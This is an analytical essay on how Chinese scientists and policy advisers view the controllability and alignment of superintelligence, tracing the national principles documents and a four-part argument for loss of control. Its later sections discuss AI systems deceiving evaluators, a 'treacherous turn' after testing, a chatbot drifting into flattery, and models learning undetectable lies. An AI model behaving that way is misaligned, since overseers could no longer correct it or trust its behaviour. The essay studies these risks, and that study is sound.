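# Chinese scientists on whether superintelligence can be controlled and aligned

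## The people, institutions and terms

Superintelligence is a hypothetical form of artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. Since about 2015, Chinese computer scientists and policy advisers have argued over whether people could control it and whether anyone should build it. Some think that a more intelligent system would escape human control whatever its makers did. Others hope to give it human values, or to have people and machines adapt to one another, and a few want a ban on building it. Another group thinks that failing to develop AI is the greater danger.

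Ten people appear repeatedly in this debate. All work at universities or laboratories that the Chinese state funds, and several advise the government. Chinese usage puts the family name first, so Zeng Yi appears as "Yi Zeng" on English-language conference pages. Andrew Yao (Yao Qizhi) is the only one who goes by an English name.

### The scientists and advisers

In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) describe academics as main channels for policy ideas in China and say they often advise senior party leaders. According to the study, university presidents are generally Communist Party officials, so research priorities stay in line with national goals. None of the ten is therefore as independent of the state as a campaigning charity might be, though they differ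 in how directly they deal with its leaders.

Fu Ying has the longest government career. She rose to vice minister of foreign affairs and now heads Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, which has long held talks on AI and national security with American think tanks. Xue Lan, a policy scholar at Tsinghua, is an outside adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet. He chaired the expert body under the Ministry of Science and Technology that issued AI ethics norms in 2021.

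In 2018 Gao Wen led a study session on AI for Xi Jinping and the Communist Party's Politburo, according to The Wire China, a news magazine that compiled a Who's Who of Chinese AI in early 2025. Gao is a party member, a professor at Peking University and the founding director of Peng Cheng Laboratory, but he holds no ministry post.

Zeng Yi is a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, where he works on brain-inspired AI and on ethics. He sits on the national committee for the governance of new-generation AI and has served on the United Nations' advisory body on AI. According to SCAI's *Yi Zeng* (2025), a speaker biography from the Singapore Conference on AI, he founded the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and a Beijing laboratory for "superalignment".

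Andrew Yao is the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, and Xi has sent him a public letter of praise. He leads two institutes at Tsinghua. He is also a main convener of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. The meetings began in October 2023, and each ends in a joint statement.

Huang Tiejun, a computer scientist at Peking University and a Communist Party member for almost three decades, chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. By 2015 he was writing about machines that might surpass the human brain, which makes him one of the first in the debate. Zhou Bowen joined later from industry, having spent more than a decade at IBM in the United States and then run AI at the online retailer JD.com. He is now director and chief scientist of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence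 Laboratory, a chair professor at Tsinghua and the founder of a company, Frontis.ai, according to his research group's page, TsinghuaC3I's *Bowen Zhou*.

Zhang Bo helped set up Tsinghua's AI research group in 1978 and later served as an expert on a national high-technology programme. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, a 2026 newsletter essay, counts him among the founders of the field in China. It also notes that he is chief scientist of RealAI, which sells AI security products, and so has some incentive to stress AI's dangers.

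Zhang Yaqin was chairman of Microsoft China, then president of the search company Baidu from 2014 to 2019, and is now dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research, according to the World Economic Forum's *Ya-Qin Zhang*. Zhou Zhihua, a machine learning specialist, is a vice president of Nanjing University. The Chinese Academy of Sciences elected him a member in November 2025.

### The laboratories behind them

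Six of the ten (Fu, Xue, Yao, Zhang Bo, Zhang Yaqin and Zhou Bowen) have posts at Tsinghua, China's leading university for science and engineering. Tsinghua is a central member of the China AI Safety and Development Association, the coalition that represents the country in dealings with foreign AI safety institutes. Huang and Gao work at Peking University, Tsinghua's rival.

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), founded in 2018, produced Wudao, one of the first Chinese large language models. The Wire China describes it as a nonprofit under state control. Huang told an interviewer in May 2025 that its task was "doing what universities can't do and what enterprises are reluctant to do" (translated by Peking University's Brain-inspired Lab). The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory has a similar role in Shanghai, the other big centre of Chinese AI, and its staff do much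 of the country's best work testing models for dangerous capabilities.

The Chinese government funds Peng Cheng Laboratory. In January 2025 the US Department of Commerce put the laboratory on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to the organisations on it. Of the ten state-backed research institutions that The Wire China listed, it was the only one under American sanctions.

The Chinese Academy of Sciences elects distinguished scientists as members, which is an honour, and also runs research institutes with their own staff. Zhang Bo and Zhou Zhihua are members. Zeng Yi works at one of the institutes, the Institute of Automation.

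### The vocabulary

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Artificial general intelligence, AGI (通用人工智能) | AI able to do the full range of human intellectual tasks; in older official texts the same words can mean only "general-purpose AI" |
| Superintelligence (超级智能) | AI that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field |
| Strong AI (强人工智能) | In Chinese debate, often a machine with a mind, self-awareness or will of its own, and not merely a capable one |
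| *Anquan* (安全) | Both "safety" and "security" |
| Controllability (可控) | The property that people can predict, direct, correct and stop a system |
| Loss of control (失控) | A state in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system |
| Alignment (对齐) | Making an AI system's goals and behaviour accord with human intentions and values |
| Superalignment | Alignment of systems more capable than the people who must supervise them |
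| Symbiosis (共生) | The proposal that people and advanced AI live together and adapt to each other, instead of one only commanding the other |
| Red line | A capability or behaviour that no AI system should have or show |
| Recursive self-improvement | AI building better AI in a repeating loop with little human help |

Two of these terms, "strong AI (AGI)" and *anquan*, cause most of the difficulty, and they can appear together. *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) has seven authors, including Huang Tiejun and Gao Wen. Its Chinese abstract opens with a sentence that translates roughly as "On entering the era of strong AI (AGI), humanity may face major *anquan* risks."

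The Chinese word *anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security". The paper's published English version has "security risks", which an English reader might take to mean hacking or stolen models. But the paper traces the risks to uninterpretable models, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and an uncontrollable "autonomous consciousness", which most English-speaking researchers would class as safety problems. Translating *anquan* as "safety" can mislead just as easily. Singer and colleagues point out that China's 2023 rules on generative AI require *anquan* assessments, which deal mainly with politically sensitive content. A scientist who calls for more *anquan* may therefore be thinking of human extinction and an official of censorship, so translators can only choose the English word from context.

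"Strong AI" is harder to define because Chinese writers disagree about what it means. Liu and colleagues put "AGI" in brackets after the term, as if the two were the same, but they also list consciousness as a source of danger. Li (2024), in *Theory of Cognitive Relativity*, defines strong AI by consciousness rather than capability. Under Li's definition, the sentence about the era of strong AI would be a prediction about conscious machines, and a system without any inner life would not count as strong AI even if it outperformed every human at every task.

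In *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI* (2023), Zeng and Sun define strong AI by capability alone, as human-level AI and superintelligence taken together, without mentioning consciousness. They used this definition in a 2021 survey of 1,032 people in China. Some respondents still said strong AI was impossible because it depends on consciousness and emotions, which they believed machines cannot have. A few of the "no" answers may therefore be about whether machines can be conscious rather than how capable they can become.

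The ambiguity can also make a scientist look more opposed to AI than he is. *Inspired, but not mimicking* (Zhao, 2022), a record of a 2022 forum for the journal *National Science Review*, has a section headed "Do we need strong AI with consciousness and emotion?" When the chair asked whether AI needed them, Zhou Zhihua saw no need to create self-conscious machines that might disobey people. His answer sounds like a case against AGI if "strong AI" is taken to mean highly capable AI, but he was asked about consciousness and emotion, and his answer does not rule out very capable tools.

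"General AI" is also ambiguous, though less so. People use it both for one system that can do several tasks and for an agent with the whole of human intelligence. Tan Tieniu, a pattern-recognition researcher at the Institute of Automation, told the forum that the first would be a good thing but that the second was neither possible nor necessary. The second meaning is now common in industry. Eddie Wu, chief executive of Alibaba, has described AGI as a system with human-level general cognitive abilities and as a stage on the way to superintelligence, according to the newsletter High Capacity.

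"Controllable" also has a second use. The journal that published Liu and colleagues placed their paper under a theme heading that pairs *anquan* with *zizhu kekong* (自主可控), "independent and controllable", a stock phrase for technology that China can make and run without relying on foreign suppliers. Here "controllable" refers to a country's control over its own supply chain, so the phrase could apply even to a machine that disobeyed its makers.

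### Reading public statements

Anyone who reads Chinese can find discussion in China of the risks of AI. But Thomas Mahnken of the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a Washington think tank, told a US congressional hearing in June 2025 that he suspected there was "no parallel conversation going on in the PRC". It would also be a mistake to assume that every professor who takes part in the discussion speaks for Beijing.

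Logogram takes a sensible middle view of what Chinese experts' public statements reveal. Politically astute experts usually keep quiet about beliefs that conflict with party guidelines, and prominent ones may sometimes repeat a message on instruction, whether or not they agree with it. But where the top leadership has not settled on a view, experts have considerable room, within vague limits, to comment on their own field, so what they choose to say is some indication of what they think.

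If that is right, the date of a statement matters as much as its wording. Praise for a policy the leadership has already announced is weak evidence of what the speaker believes, since he could hardly have said anything else. A worry that goes beyond announced policy is stronger evidence, because he could have kept it to himself. Silence is almost no evidence, since it could come from agreement, indifference or caution.

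State media give a rough idea of what scientists can say publicly. In China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), Zeng Yi explains to Peng Fei, a commentator at the party newspaper People's Daily, why safety should be the top priority. The editors introduced the interview with an open letter calling for a "prohibition" on developing superintelligence, and added that the views did not necessarily represent those of China Daily. Newspapers routinely attach such disclaimers, so this one means little. The interview's publication shows that a scientist could discuss a ban on superintelligence in the official press in February 2026, but it falls far short of showing that the leadership sympathised.

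The audience also matters when judging whether a statement is sincere. A joint statement signed abroad might be diplomacy, since foreigners are the natural target for reassurance and the government has its own reasons to be seen at international meetings. Singer and colleagues think the government probably backs the China AI Safety and Development Association mainly because it wants to take part in global discussions. Diplomacy is a much less likely motive for a speech given in Chinese to a Chinese audience and not promoted in English. The Logogram writer observes that trying to fool foreigners with such speeches would be incredibly incompetent, and that the main effect would be on public opinion inside China.

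The venue of a talk doesn't always show who its audience was, however. When Andrew Yao warned of catastrophe in Shanghai in 2024, he was speaking at a conference that was also a high-level meeting on global AI governance. Other talks were given directly to officials, such as Gao's Politburo session and Tan's lecture on AI to the Standing Committee of China's legislature, translated as *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy* (2018). These talks are the best evidence of what people in power heard, but they are probably poor evidence of a speaker's private doubts, since few settings leave a speaker less freedom.

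Chinese-language speeches can also give a distorted picture of what experts believe. The Logogram writer thinks it plausible that some experts take up AI safety largely to place themselves among the world's farsighted technologists, and that this is more likely when their engagement is recent and limited. Even sincere concern may not lead to action. Huang Tiejun has called for investing as much in responding to risks as in development, but the academy he chairs has not been a major producer of safety research. Zhou Bowen has complained of a similar imbalance, and his laboratory in Shanghai does host one of the largest groups of safety researchers in China. Budgets and publications are therefore a useful check on speeches, although a laboratory's director does not decide alone where the money goes.

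In Zeng and Sun's survey, 68.41 per cent of all respondents thought that strong AI would pose a risk to human existence, and 77.13 per cent thought that people should develop it anyway. Respondents could answer anonymously, which removed some of the pressure on them and makes their worry hard to dismiss as showmanship. But the researchers distributed the questionnaire partly through friends and WeChat, the Chinese messaging service. Only about 29 per cent of respondents worked in AI, and all the responses came more than a year before ChatGPT was released.

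## Early principles documents on general AI and superintelligence

China's State Council released its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 20 July 2017. The plan is mainly about growth. It set goals for China to become the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. The State Council treated safety as a condition of meeting these goals, and told officials to minimise risk and "ensure the safe, reliable, and controllable development of AI" (*Full Translation*, 2017, by DigiChina, a project that translates Chinese technology policy).

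The plan's section on supervision suggests what the drafters meant by "controllable". Officials were to set up an early warning system, hold designers accountable, supervise how people apply AI, and develop tests and indicators for AI products. By 2025 China was to have "AI security assessment and control capabilities". The drafters wanted attention on employment in the near term and on social ethics in the long term, and elsewhere they listed harm to privacy, disruption of legal theories and strains in international relations. All of these problems could arise with AI much less intelligent than a person, and none of these passages deals with a system that escapes control because it is more capable than its operators.

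The State Council's plan lists "robot alienation" among the problems that China should study with other countries, but doesn't explain the term. The Chinese word for alienation, *yihua* (异化), is also the Marxist term for people being dominated by the things they make, so the phrase may refer to disobedient robots, though a single phrase is weak evidence for that. The plan's research programme also sets a goal for hybrids of human and machine intelligence, whose learning and reflection should "approach or exceed human intelligence levels". The State Council was thus already asking for research towards superhuman abilities, at least in systems that kept people involved, and it attached no safety condition to that goal.

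### What legislators heard in 2018

In autumn 2018 Tan Tieniu, then deputy secretary-general of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, gave a lecture to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the body that passes most Chinese laws. Tan said that the recent breakthroughs were all in specialised AI, such as image recognition and the board game Go, and that general AI was "still in its starting phase". He said existing systems were very weak at abstraction and reasoning. But he described the move from specialised to general AI as an inevitable trend, and pointed to DeepMind and a Microsoft laboratory with more than 100 scientists as evidence that others were pursuing it.

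He called all-round human-level intelligence in machines the "grand ultimate goal of AI". Four years later, at the 2022 forum, he said that an agent with all of human intelligence was neither possible nor necessary. He may have changed his mind, or he may have felt less free to express doubts in the earlier lecture, which was on a national strategy.

Tan's lecture was reassuring about loss of control. He described a "devil camp" of people who thought AI was more dangerous than nuclear weapons and liable to start a third world war. He said it was a misconception that robots would rule the world within 30 years, or that AI had already reached the level of a five-year-old child, and he warned that such ideas would hold back AI's development. His only real argument was that existing systems were weak. That is a fair reason to doubt the 30-year prediction, but it has little bearing on whether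 people could control a general system once someone had built one.

Tan also used "controllable" in both senses when he spoke to the legislators. He wanted laws to ensure AI's "secure, controllable, and reliable development", and an "independent and controllable" Chinese supply of chips and software, so that China would not suffer again as it had when the United States banned sales to the telecoms company ZTE. He spent far longer on the supply chain.

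Tan conceded that China lagged in AI legislation and risk management. He mentioned the 23 Asilomar principles as an example of what others had done. They came out of a 2017 conference organised by the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that works on extreme risks. Five of the principles are about long-term issues, including superintelligence and self-improving AI, but Tan did not discuss them.

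### The Harmonious AI Principles and the Beijing AI Principles

Zeng Yi's Harmonious Artificial Intelligence Principles appeared in 2018 on a website of the Institute of Automation. That December, *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles* (Zeng, Lu and Huangfu, 2018) compared them with 26 other sets of AI principles from governments, companies and nonprofits. None of the other sets came from China. The researchers chose ten topics, listed keywords for each, added words of similar meaning using a language model, and counted how many topics each set mentioned.

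The Harmonious principles covered eight of the ten, ranking joint seventh, but came only sixteenth by keyword count because they gave little detail. Zeng's group was scoring its own work, and keyword counts don't measure the quality of a principle. The more useful finding is that most of the 27 sets did not cover AGI or superintelligence. Zeng and colleagues urged organisations to plan for both early so that they could prepare for the risks.

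Most existing sets of AI principles were human-centred, meaning that AI existed to benefit people. Zeng and colleagues thought that human society was itself changing, and that "harmonious" principles should consider both people and future AI "as cognitive living systems". In slides for a November 2020 talk, *Building Ethical AI for the Human-AI Symbiotic Society*, Zeng (2020) traced the idea to Confucian harmony and listed it as a separate school of thought from the Future of Life Institute's "beneficial AI". He later expanded it into *Principles on Symbiosis for Natural Life and Living AI* (2023).

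Zeng was also lead drafter of the Beijing AI Principles, which the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) released on 25 May 2019. The 15 principles are grouped under research and development, use, and governance. In the English text, *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles*, the last principle, "Long-term Planning", says people should encourage continuous research on "the potential risks of Augmented Intelligence, Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) and Superintelligence" and consider "strategic designs" that would always keep AI beneficial to society and nature.

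Peking University, Tsinghua, two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and an industry alliance unveiled the principles jointly with BAAI, according to China Daily's *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for intl cooperation* (2019). *Beijing AI Principles* (2019), a commentary on the technology news site TechNode, also lists Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent as backers. So China's largest internet companies had endorsed a document that treated superintelligence as a subject for serious research, only months after Tan had told legislators to calm the public's panic about AI.

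The endorsers committed themselves to very little, though, because the principles were an "initiative" with no body to check compliance and no penalty for ignoring them. TechNode found the text bland on the surface but thought the principles advanced the global discussion.

The long-term clause is weaker than most of the others. It does not require anyone in particular to do the research or consider the strategic designs, so a company could comply without doing either, provided it did not discourage others. The clause comes under governance, while the instruction to improve the "controllability" of AI systems comes under research and development and does not mention AGI.

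### The national texts of 2019 and 2021

On 17 June 2019, just over three weeks later, a national expert committee published eight governance principles for "responsible AI". The government office in charge of carrying out the 2017 plan had set up the committee, and Xue Lan chaired it. New America, the American think tank that then hosted DigiChina, lists Zeng Yi, Huang Tiejun and Zhou Bowen, who was still at JD.com, among the committee's members in its *Translation*. The committee took suggestions online and consulted experts in several rounds before publishing the principles.

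The National Governance Committee for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence kept the substance of the Beijing clause but not its terms. In the Chinese original, *新一代人工智能治理原则* (2019), the eighth principle, on "agile governance", ends by calling for continued research and foresight on the potential risks of 未来更高级人工智能, literally "future more advanced AI". The official English version, *Governance Principles for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2019), has "higher level of AI in the future". DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) renders the phrase more loosely as "increasingly advanced AI", which could refer to near-term products.

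The sentence would not have counted as a mention under the keyword list that Zeng and colleagues had used six months earlier, which looked for "AGI" and "superintelligence". Zeng sat on the committee, so the members knew the more specific words. They may have preferred a phrase that would not become outdated, or one that did not commit a government-appointed body to the view that superintelligence was possible. A reader who had not seen the Beijing text would have little reason to think of superintelligence when reading it.

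The national wording is firmer in one respect. The committee called for research to continue, whereas the Beijing drafters wanted people to encourage it. The national text still has no legal force, and *Governance Principles for a New Generation of Artificial Intelligence*, its entry in the AGORA database of AI laws and policies, describes the eight principles as "aspirational".

In September 2021 the same committee issued a longer set of ethical norms that went further on control than its 2019 document. The committee wrote that people should be free to end an interaction with an AI system or halt its operation at any time, and that AI should always remain under human control. But it left out the earlier sentence on future, more advanced AI and did not mention AGI or superintelligence. Over about two years, the principles documents had gone from giving the subject its own clause, to mentioning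 it vaguely, to omitting it, while their language on controlling ordinary AI products grew stronger.

### The wording beside Asilomar

Zeng and colleagues had analysed the Asilomar principles closely in 2018, so the Beijing drafters knew them well. The table sets the closest clauses side by side, with their numbers from the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017).

| Subject | Asilomar, 2017 | Beijing, May 2019 | National, June 2019 |
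|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Research should create "beneficial intelligence" (1) | AI should benefit humanity and the environment | AI should increase humanity's common well-being |
| Racing | Teams should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety (5) | Cooperation should prevent a "malicious AI race" | Nothing on racing |
| Safety | Systems should be safe for their whole lifetime, verifiably so where feasible (6) | Continuous efforts to improve reliability and controllability | Similar, plus a capacity to assess safety |
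| Values | The goals and behaviour of highly autonomous systems should assuredly align with human values (10) | Research and development should conform to human values | AI development should conform to human values and ethics |
| Delegation | People should choose how and whether to hand decisions to AI (16) | General respect for human autonomy | Nothing comparable |
| Limits of AI | Avoid strong assumptions about them (19) | Nothing comparable | Nothing comparable |
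| Extreme risks | Planning and mitigation in proportion to expected impact (21) | Research on the risks of AGI and superintelligence | Research on the risks of more advanced AI |
| Self-improving AI | Strict safety and control measures (22) | Nothing comparable | Nothing comparable |
| Superintelligence | Only for widely shared ideals and all humanity (23) | "Strategic designs" to keep AI beneficial | Keep AI developing in humanity's favour |

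The large overlap in the top half of the table is weak evidence of borrowing. Human values, dignity and shared benefit appear in many of the 27 sets that Zeng and colleagues collected, and the Beijing drafters could have taken them from any of these. The concern about racing and the explicit mention of superintelligence are rarer, and Asilomar is the most likely source for the two together.

The principles in the row on values differ in a way that matters for alignment. Under Asilomar's tenth principle, designers should be able to give assurance that an AI system's goals match human values while it operates. In both Chinese texts, the development of AI must instead conform to human values. That requirement applies to what people do, and a laboratory could follow every rule of research ethics and still build a system with the wrong goals.

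The most telling omission from the Beijing text is any equivalent of the self-improvement clause. Zeng and colleagues had cited that clause five months earlier, in December 2018, and described self-improvement in an advanced AI system as a trait "we should be very cautious about". It may have been hard to get a long list of universities and companies to sign up to "strict" measures against something none of them could yet build.

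Some of what the Chinese drafters wrote was new. The Beijing text makes nature a beneficiary of AI along with humanity. It extends long-term planning to "augmented intelligence", which covers people whose abilities technology has enhanced. It also calls for caution about AI applications that could have huge effects on employment. The national text includes "human-machine harmony" in its first principle, which is close to Zeng's language, but nothing in the text suggests that the committee regarded AI as a living party.

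One Chinese translation of the Asilomar principles also introduced the problem of control for its readers in the first principle, which in English is about purpose. The English principle is that research should aim at beneficial intelligence and not "undirected intelligence". The bilingual version of the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* on a Shanghai Jiao Tong University website translates "undirected" as 不受(人类)控制的, "not under (human) control".

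### No test, threshold or duty to stop

None of the Chinese texts from 2017 to 2021 includes a test for whether a system is becoming too capable to control, sets a capability level at which extra precautions begin, or requires anyone to stop development. The 2017 plan called for testing methods and safety certification, but for AI products in general. Under the Beijing principles, a company that found in 2019 that its model could improve itself without help would have had to keep working on controllability, but it could have continued training the model in the meantime.

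The Asilomar principles had the same weakness, since their drafters never defined "strict safety and control measures" or said who would judge whether a developer had taken them. The Chinese drafters therefore had no mechanism to copy from Asilomar, and nobody else had published a widely accepted one by then. A fairer criticism is that they left out the situations that would require a mechanism, especially self-improvement. Chinese officials returned to loss of control in the safety frameworks of 2024 and 2025.

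The 2021 norms give people who use or operate a system the right to halt it, which is the closest these texts come to a stopping rule. Those people may choose never to use that right. It also depends on the system stopping when told to. That is a safe assumption for a delivery app or a chatbot, but the scientists who doubt that people can control superintelligence think it would fail for a machine more intelligent than its operators.

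## The argument that a more intelligent machine cannot be controlled

Several Chinese scientists have given reasons to doubt that a machine more intelligent than its operators would stop when told to. They gave these reasons separately, over about ten years, but four of their claims fit together into one argument:

1. Machines can surpass the human brain (Huang Tiejun, 2015).
2. A machine needs freedom to become intelligent, and freedom weakens people's control over it (Zhang Bo).
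3. A sufficiently intelligent model will deceive people (Andrew Yao, 2025).
4. Nothing gives a superintelligence a reason to protect people (Zeng Yi, 2023).

If all four are true, people could build a machine they could not fully direct, whose good behaviour proved nothing, and that had no reason to spare them. The scientists might reject parts of this reconstruction. Huang was hopeful about superintelligence in the same article the opening claim comes from, and Zhang has recommended ways to supervise AI, which would be pointless if control were impossible.

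The argument supports the conclusion that nobody has yet shown how people could control a superintelligence. It does not prove that they never could, because its claims about freedom and deception are stronger than the reasons given for them.

### Machines can surpass the brain

Huang's article, whose title translates as "Can humans build a 'super brain'?", appeared in the newspaper China Reading Weekly on 7 January 2015. According to Logogram, he concluded that nothing fundamental stopped a machine from matching or surpassing the human brain, whether engineers approximated the brain physically or simulated it. He also thought technology was progressing exponentially, so people would know by 2025 whether machines could surpass them.

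His reasons were that engineers could replicate the brain's functions, that machines could learn from a growing stock of data, and that electronic devices outperform biological tissue. A machine might also run continuously and indefinitely, cooperate with other machines at any scale, and improve itself repeatedly.

Huang's point about replicating the brain is the most solid, because the brain is a physical object and no known law of nature limits its abilities to living tissue. But a perfect copy would only equal a person, so he needs his other reasons to show that machines could surpass people, and these vary in strength. A machine that thought like one person but a thousand times faster, or that engineers copied ten thousand times, would outdo any individual even if its ideas were no better. Recursive self-improvement is more speculative, because each improvement might be harder to find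 than the last.

Exponential trends are the weakest support. William Wang (2015), a Chinese computer scientist then at Carnegie Mellon University, criticized that kind of reasoning in a column for the China Computer Federation's journal. He asked whether the theory of the "singularity", the supposed moment when machines overtake human intelligence and transform society, was science or junk science. Wang was responding to an American blog post that had spread widely on WeChat in translation, and he complained that its hand-drawn charts had no sources or real data. He also traced the idea to the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who predicted in 1993 that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within 30 years, a period that ended in 2023 without a superintelligence.

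Huang's own predicted dates have held up better, partly because they were cautious. In 2023 he observed that AI was already superhuman in narrow respects, since large language models had more general knowledge than any individual. But in 2024 he still thought machines that could do anything a person can do were about 20 years away, close to the date he had in mind in 2015, around 2045.

Other Chinese scientists have questioned how soon such machines can be built, or whether they should be, more than whether they are possible. Liu, Huang and colleagues summarised the disagreement in a 2021 paper on countermeasures. Zhang Bo thought that existing methods were flawed and that real AI was far off. The mathematician Xu Zongben expected decades of work on problems that were fundamentally mathematical. In January 2018 Zhou Zhihua wrote that mainstream researchers were not aiming at AGI and advised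 against actively pursuing it, because of what it might lead to. Huang replied in the same journal a month later that people could not confine themselves to narrow AI, because nothing could stop the evolution of intelligence. Neither Zhou's position nor Xu's contradicts the claim that machines can surpass the brain, and Zhou's advice would make little sense if he had thought AGI impossible.

The way engineers build such a machine also matters for control. Huang preferred a brain-based route, and *Brain-like Machine* (Huang, Yu and Liu, 2019) reviewed hardware that would escape the theoretical limits of classical computers. An exact copy of a human brain might inherit some human motives, but a system trained on data need not, and most progress since 2015 has come from such training. Huang hoped that a super brain would be less "psychologically narrow-minded" than people and that humanity might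 merge with it, but he admitted that "whether we'll encounter angels or devils remains to be seen".

### Intelligence and freedom

Zhang Bo thinks that intelligence and control conflict. He has said that machines cannot become intelligent if they completely obey people, and that people must allow them "a certain degree of freedom and initiative". A machine that only carries out instructions can do no more than its instructions cover, so people who want it to solve problems they cannot solve themselves have to leave some decisions to it.

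Zhang is right that delegation of this kind means giving up some control, but a machine can be free to choose its means without being free to choose its ends. A passenger who names a destination and lets the driver choose the route keeps the control that matters most. Freedom over means becomes dangerous when people cannot say exactly what they want, and more dangerous as the machine gets better at finding means that nobody had thought of. Liu and colleagues use the example of an AI system with the goal of keeping people smiling. The system could make them happy or simply stimulate their facial muscles, and it would be obeying its instructions in both cases.

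The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has proposed a "scientist AI" that would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own. Withholding the freedom to act would avoid much of the problem. Yang (2025), in *Catastrophic Risks of Super-Intelligence and Pluralistic Countermeasures*, an article from Fudan University in Shanghai, reports that many consider the idea overly idealistic. It still challenges Zhang's claim, because if a machine can be highly intelligent while only answering questions, then intelligence requires freedom of thought but not freedom of action. The practical objection is that companies want agents that act, and a competitor might build one anyway.

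Zhang's best-known remark on control is about machines less intelligent than people. At the Wuzhen Internet Conference in 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT, he said that people had expected to lose control of robots only when the robots' intelligence approached or surpassed their own. Instead, he said, "we have already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary".

Zhang was talking about neural networks, which nobody programs line by line and whose outputs even their designers often fail to predict. People lack control of such a system because they do not understand it, not because it has any freedom or initiative. His main worries at the time were biased algorithms and deepfake fraud, and he dismissed the danger that people would use AI to make weapons.

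The Wuzhen remark partly weakens the argument. If people can lose control of a rudimentary machine, then loss of control doesn't come from superior intelligence, and better engineering might fix it. Zhang hopes for a "third generation" of AI that would combine the explicit knowledge of early expert systems with the learning ability of neural networks, and so be more robust, explainable and controllable. But the remark also strengthens the argument, because a developer who cannot predict a simple network has little reason to be confident about a far more capable one built by the same methods. Zhang's recommended remedies, such as rigorous evaluation, supervision from research through to use, and advance preparation for accidents, all depend on people being able to recognise bad behaviour when it occurs.

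### Does deception come from intelligence or from training?

In a June 2025 talk, Andrew Yao warned, "Once large models become sufficiently intelligent, they will deceive people." The South China Morning Post reported the talk, and *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes his prediction without his reasoning. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that opposes building superintelligence, compiled the memo to show that China is willing to cooperate, so it had reason to select the most alarmed statements it could find.

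To deceive someone, a system needs a model of what that person believes, a goal that a false belief would serve, and an opportunity. More intelligence improves the model and helps the system find opportunities, but it doesn't supply the goal. Poker programs bluff because bluffing wins money at poker. Go programs are at least as strong at their own game, but they never hide a stone because both players see the whole board. The programs behave differently because their makers rewarded different things and the games have different rules.

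An article on China-US Focus, a website about relations between the two countries, gives an example closer to everyday AI. In it, a chatbot's only objective is to make its user feel happier, and a device measures the user's happiness and reinforces whatever produced it. The chatbot begins to flatter the user, and its answers can drift away from the truth even if it is not very intelligent and has no hidden plan.

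Yao's "will" is therefore too strong. A highly intelligent model might have no goal that deception would serve. Weibing Wang, an independent researcher in China, makes the same distinction in a preprint on superintelligence. He lists three conditions for a catastrophe: harmful goals, concealed intentions and strong power. A model could meet one without the others, and Wang proposes to address all three through alignment, monitoring and limits on the power that AI can gain.

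If training produces deception, better training might remove it. In the Google DeepMind paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) treat misalignment as something developers can reduce through better oversight and more robust training. They also propose monitoring and access controls in case a model is misaligned anyway.

Training against deception becomes less reliable as a model grows more intelligent, because a developer can only penalise the lies that the developer notices. A model would avoid the penalty equally well by no longer lying or by learning to lie undetectably. This hardly matters with a weak model, whose lies are easy to spot. Greater intelligence can therefore make a motive to deceive much harder to train away, even though it does not create that motive.

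Liu and colleagues describe the extreme case, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. An AI system might obey people while it is weak and stop once its abilities exceed theirs. Bostrom calls this the "treacherous turn". If it can happen, good behaviour during testing is very weak evidence of good behaviour later.

Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a hidden harmful goal. If harmful and harmless models would both always pass the safety test, a pass leaves the chance at 10 per cent. If the test catches half of the harmful models and clears all the harmless ones, a pass lowers the chance only to about 5 per cent. Repeating the test would help only if each run had a new chance of revealing the hidden goal.

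The argument for loss of control does not depend on Yao's prediction, only on the claim that a sufficiently intelligent model could deceive people without their finding out. That claim is much easier to defend, but it supports only the more modest conclusion that if people cannot rule out deception, they cannot be sure they are in control, though they may be. Interpretability research is important because it could change this with tools that show what a model is computing, rather than how it behaves.

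### Zeng Yi's ants

Zeng Yi told a United Nations Security Council briefing on 18 July 2023 that AI posed a risk of human extinction in both the short and the long term. On the long-term risk, he said that "we haven't given superintelligence any practical reasons why they should protect humankind", and that doing so might take decades. In a March 2024 interview with Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, he said a superintelligence might be so much more intelligent than people that "it will see humans as humans see ants". He added that many people expected it to compete with humanity for resources.

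The ant comparison assumes that a large gap in intelligence produces indifference, but people's attitude to ants is poor evidence for that. People mostly ignore ants because evolution shaped human feelings around families, groups and a few useful animals. Some very intelligent people devote their lives to ants, and others avoid stepping on them for religious reasons. Bostrom and many other philosophers hold that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. If that is right, a superintelligence could be devoted to human welfare.

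Another difference is that people will choose the data, objectives and tests for any superintelligence they build. This gives them an influence over its goals that ants never had over human goals, though the difficulty of training against deception suggests that this influence could be unreliable.

The same point about goals also weakens the hope that a wise machine would naturally be kind. If intelligence doesn't bring contempt for people, it doesn't bring concern for them either, so somebody has to build that concern in. Zeng made this point to the Security Council, and his statement there holds up much better than the ant comparison. He attributed no attitude to the machine and said only that nobody had yet given it a reason to protect people.

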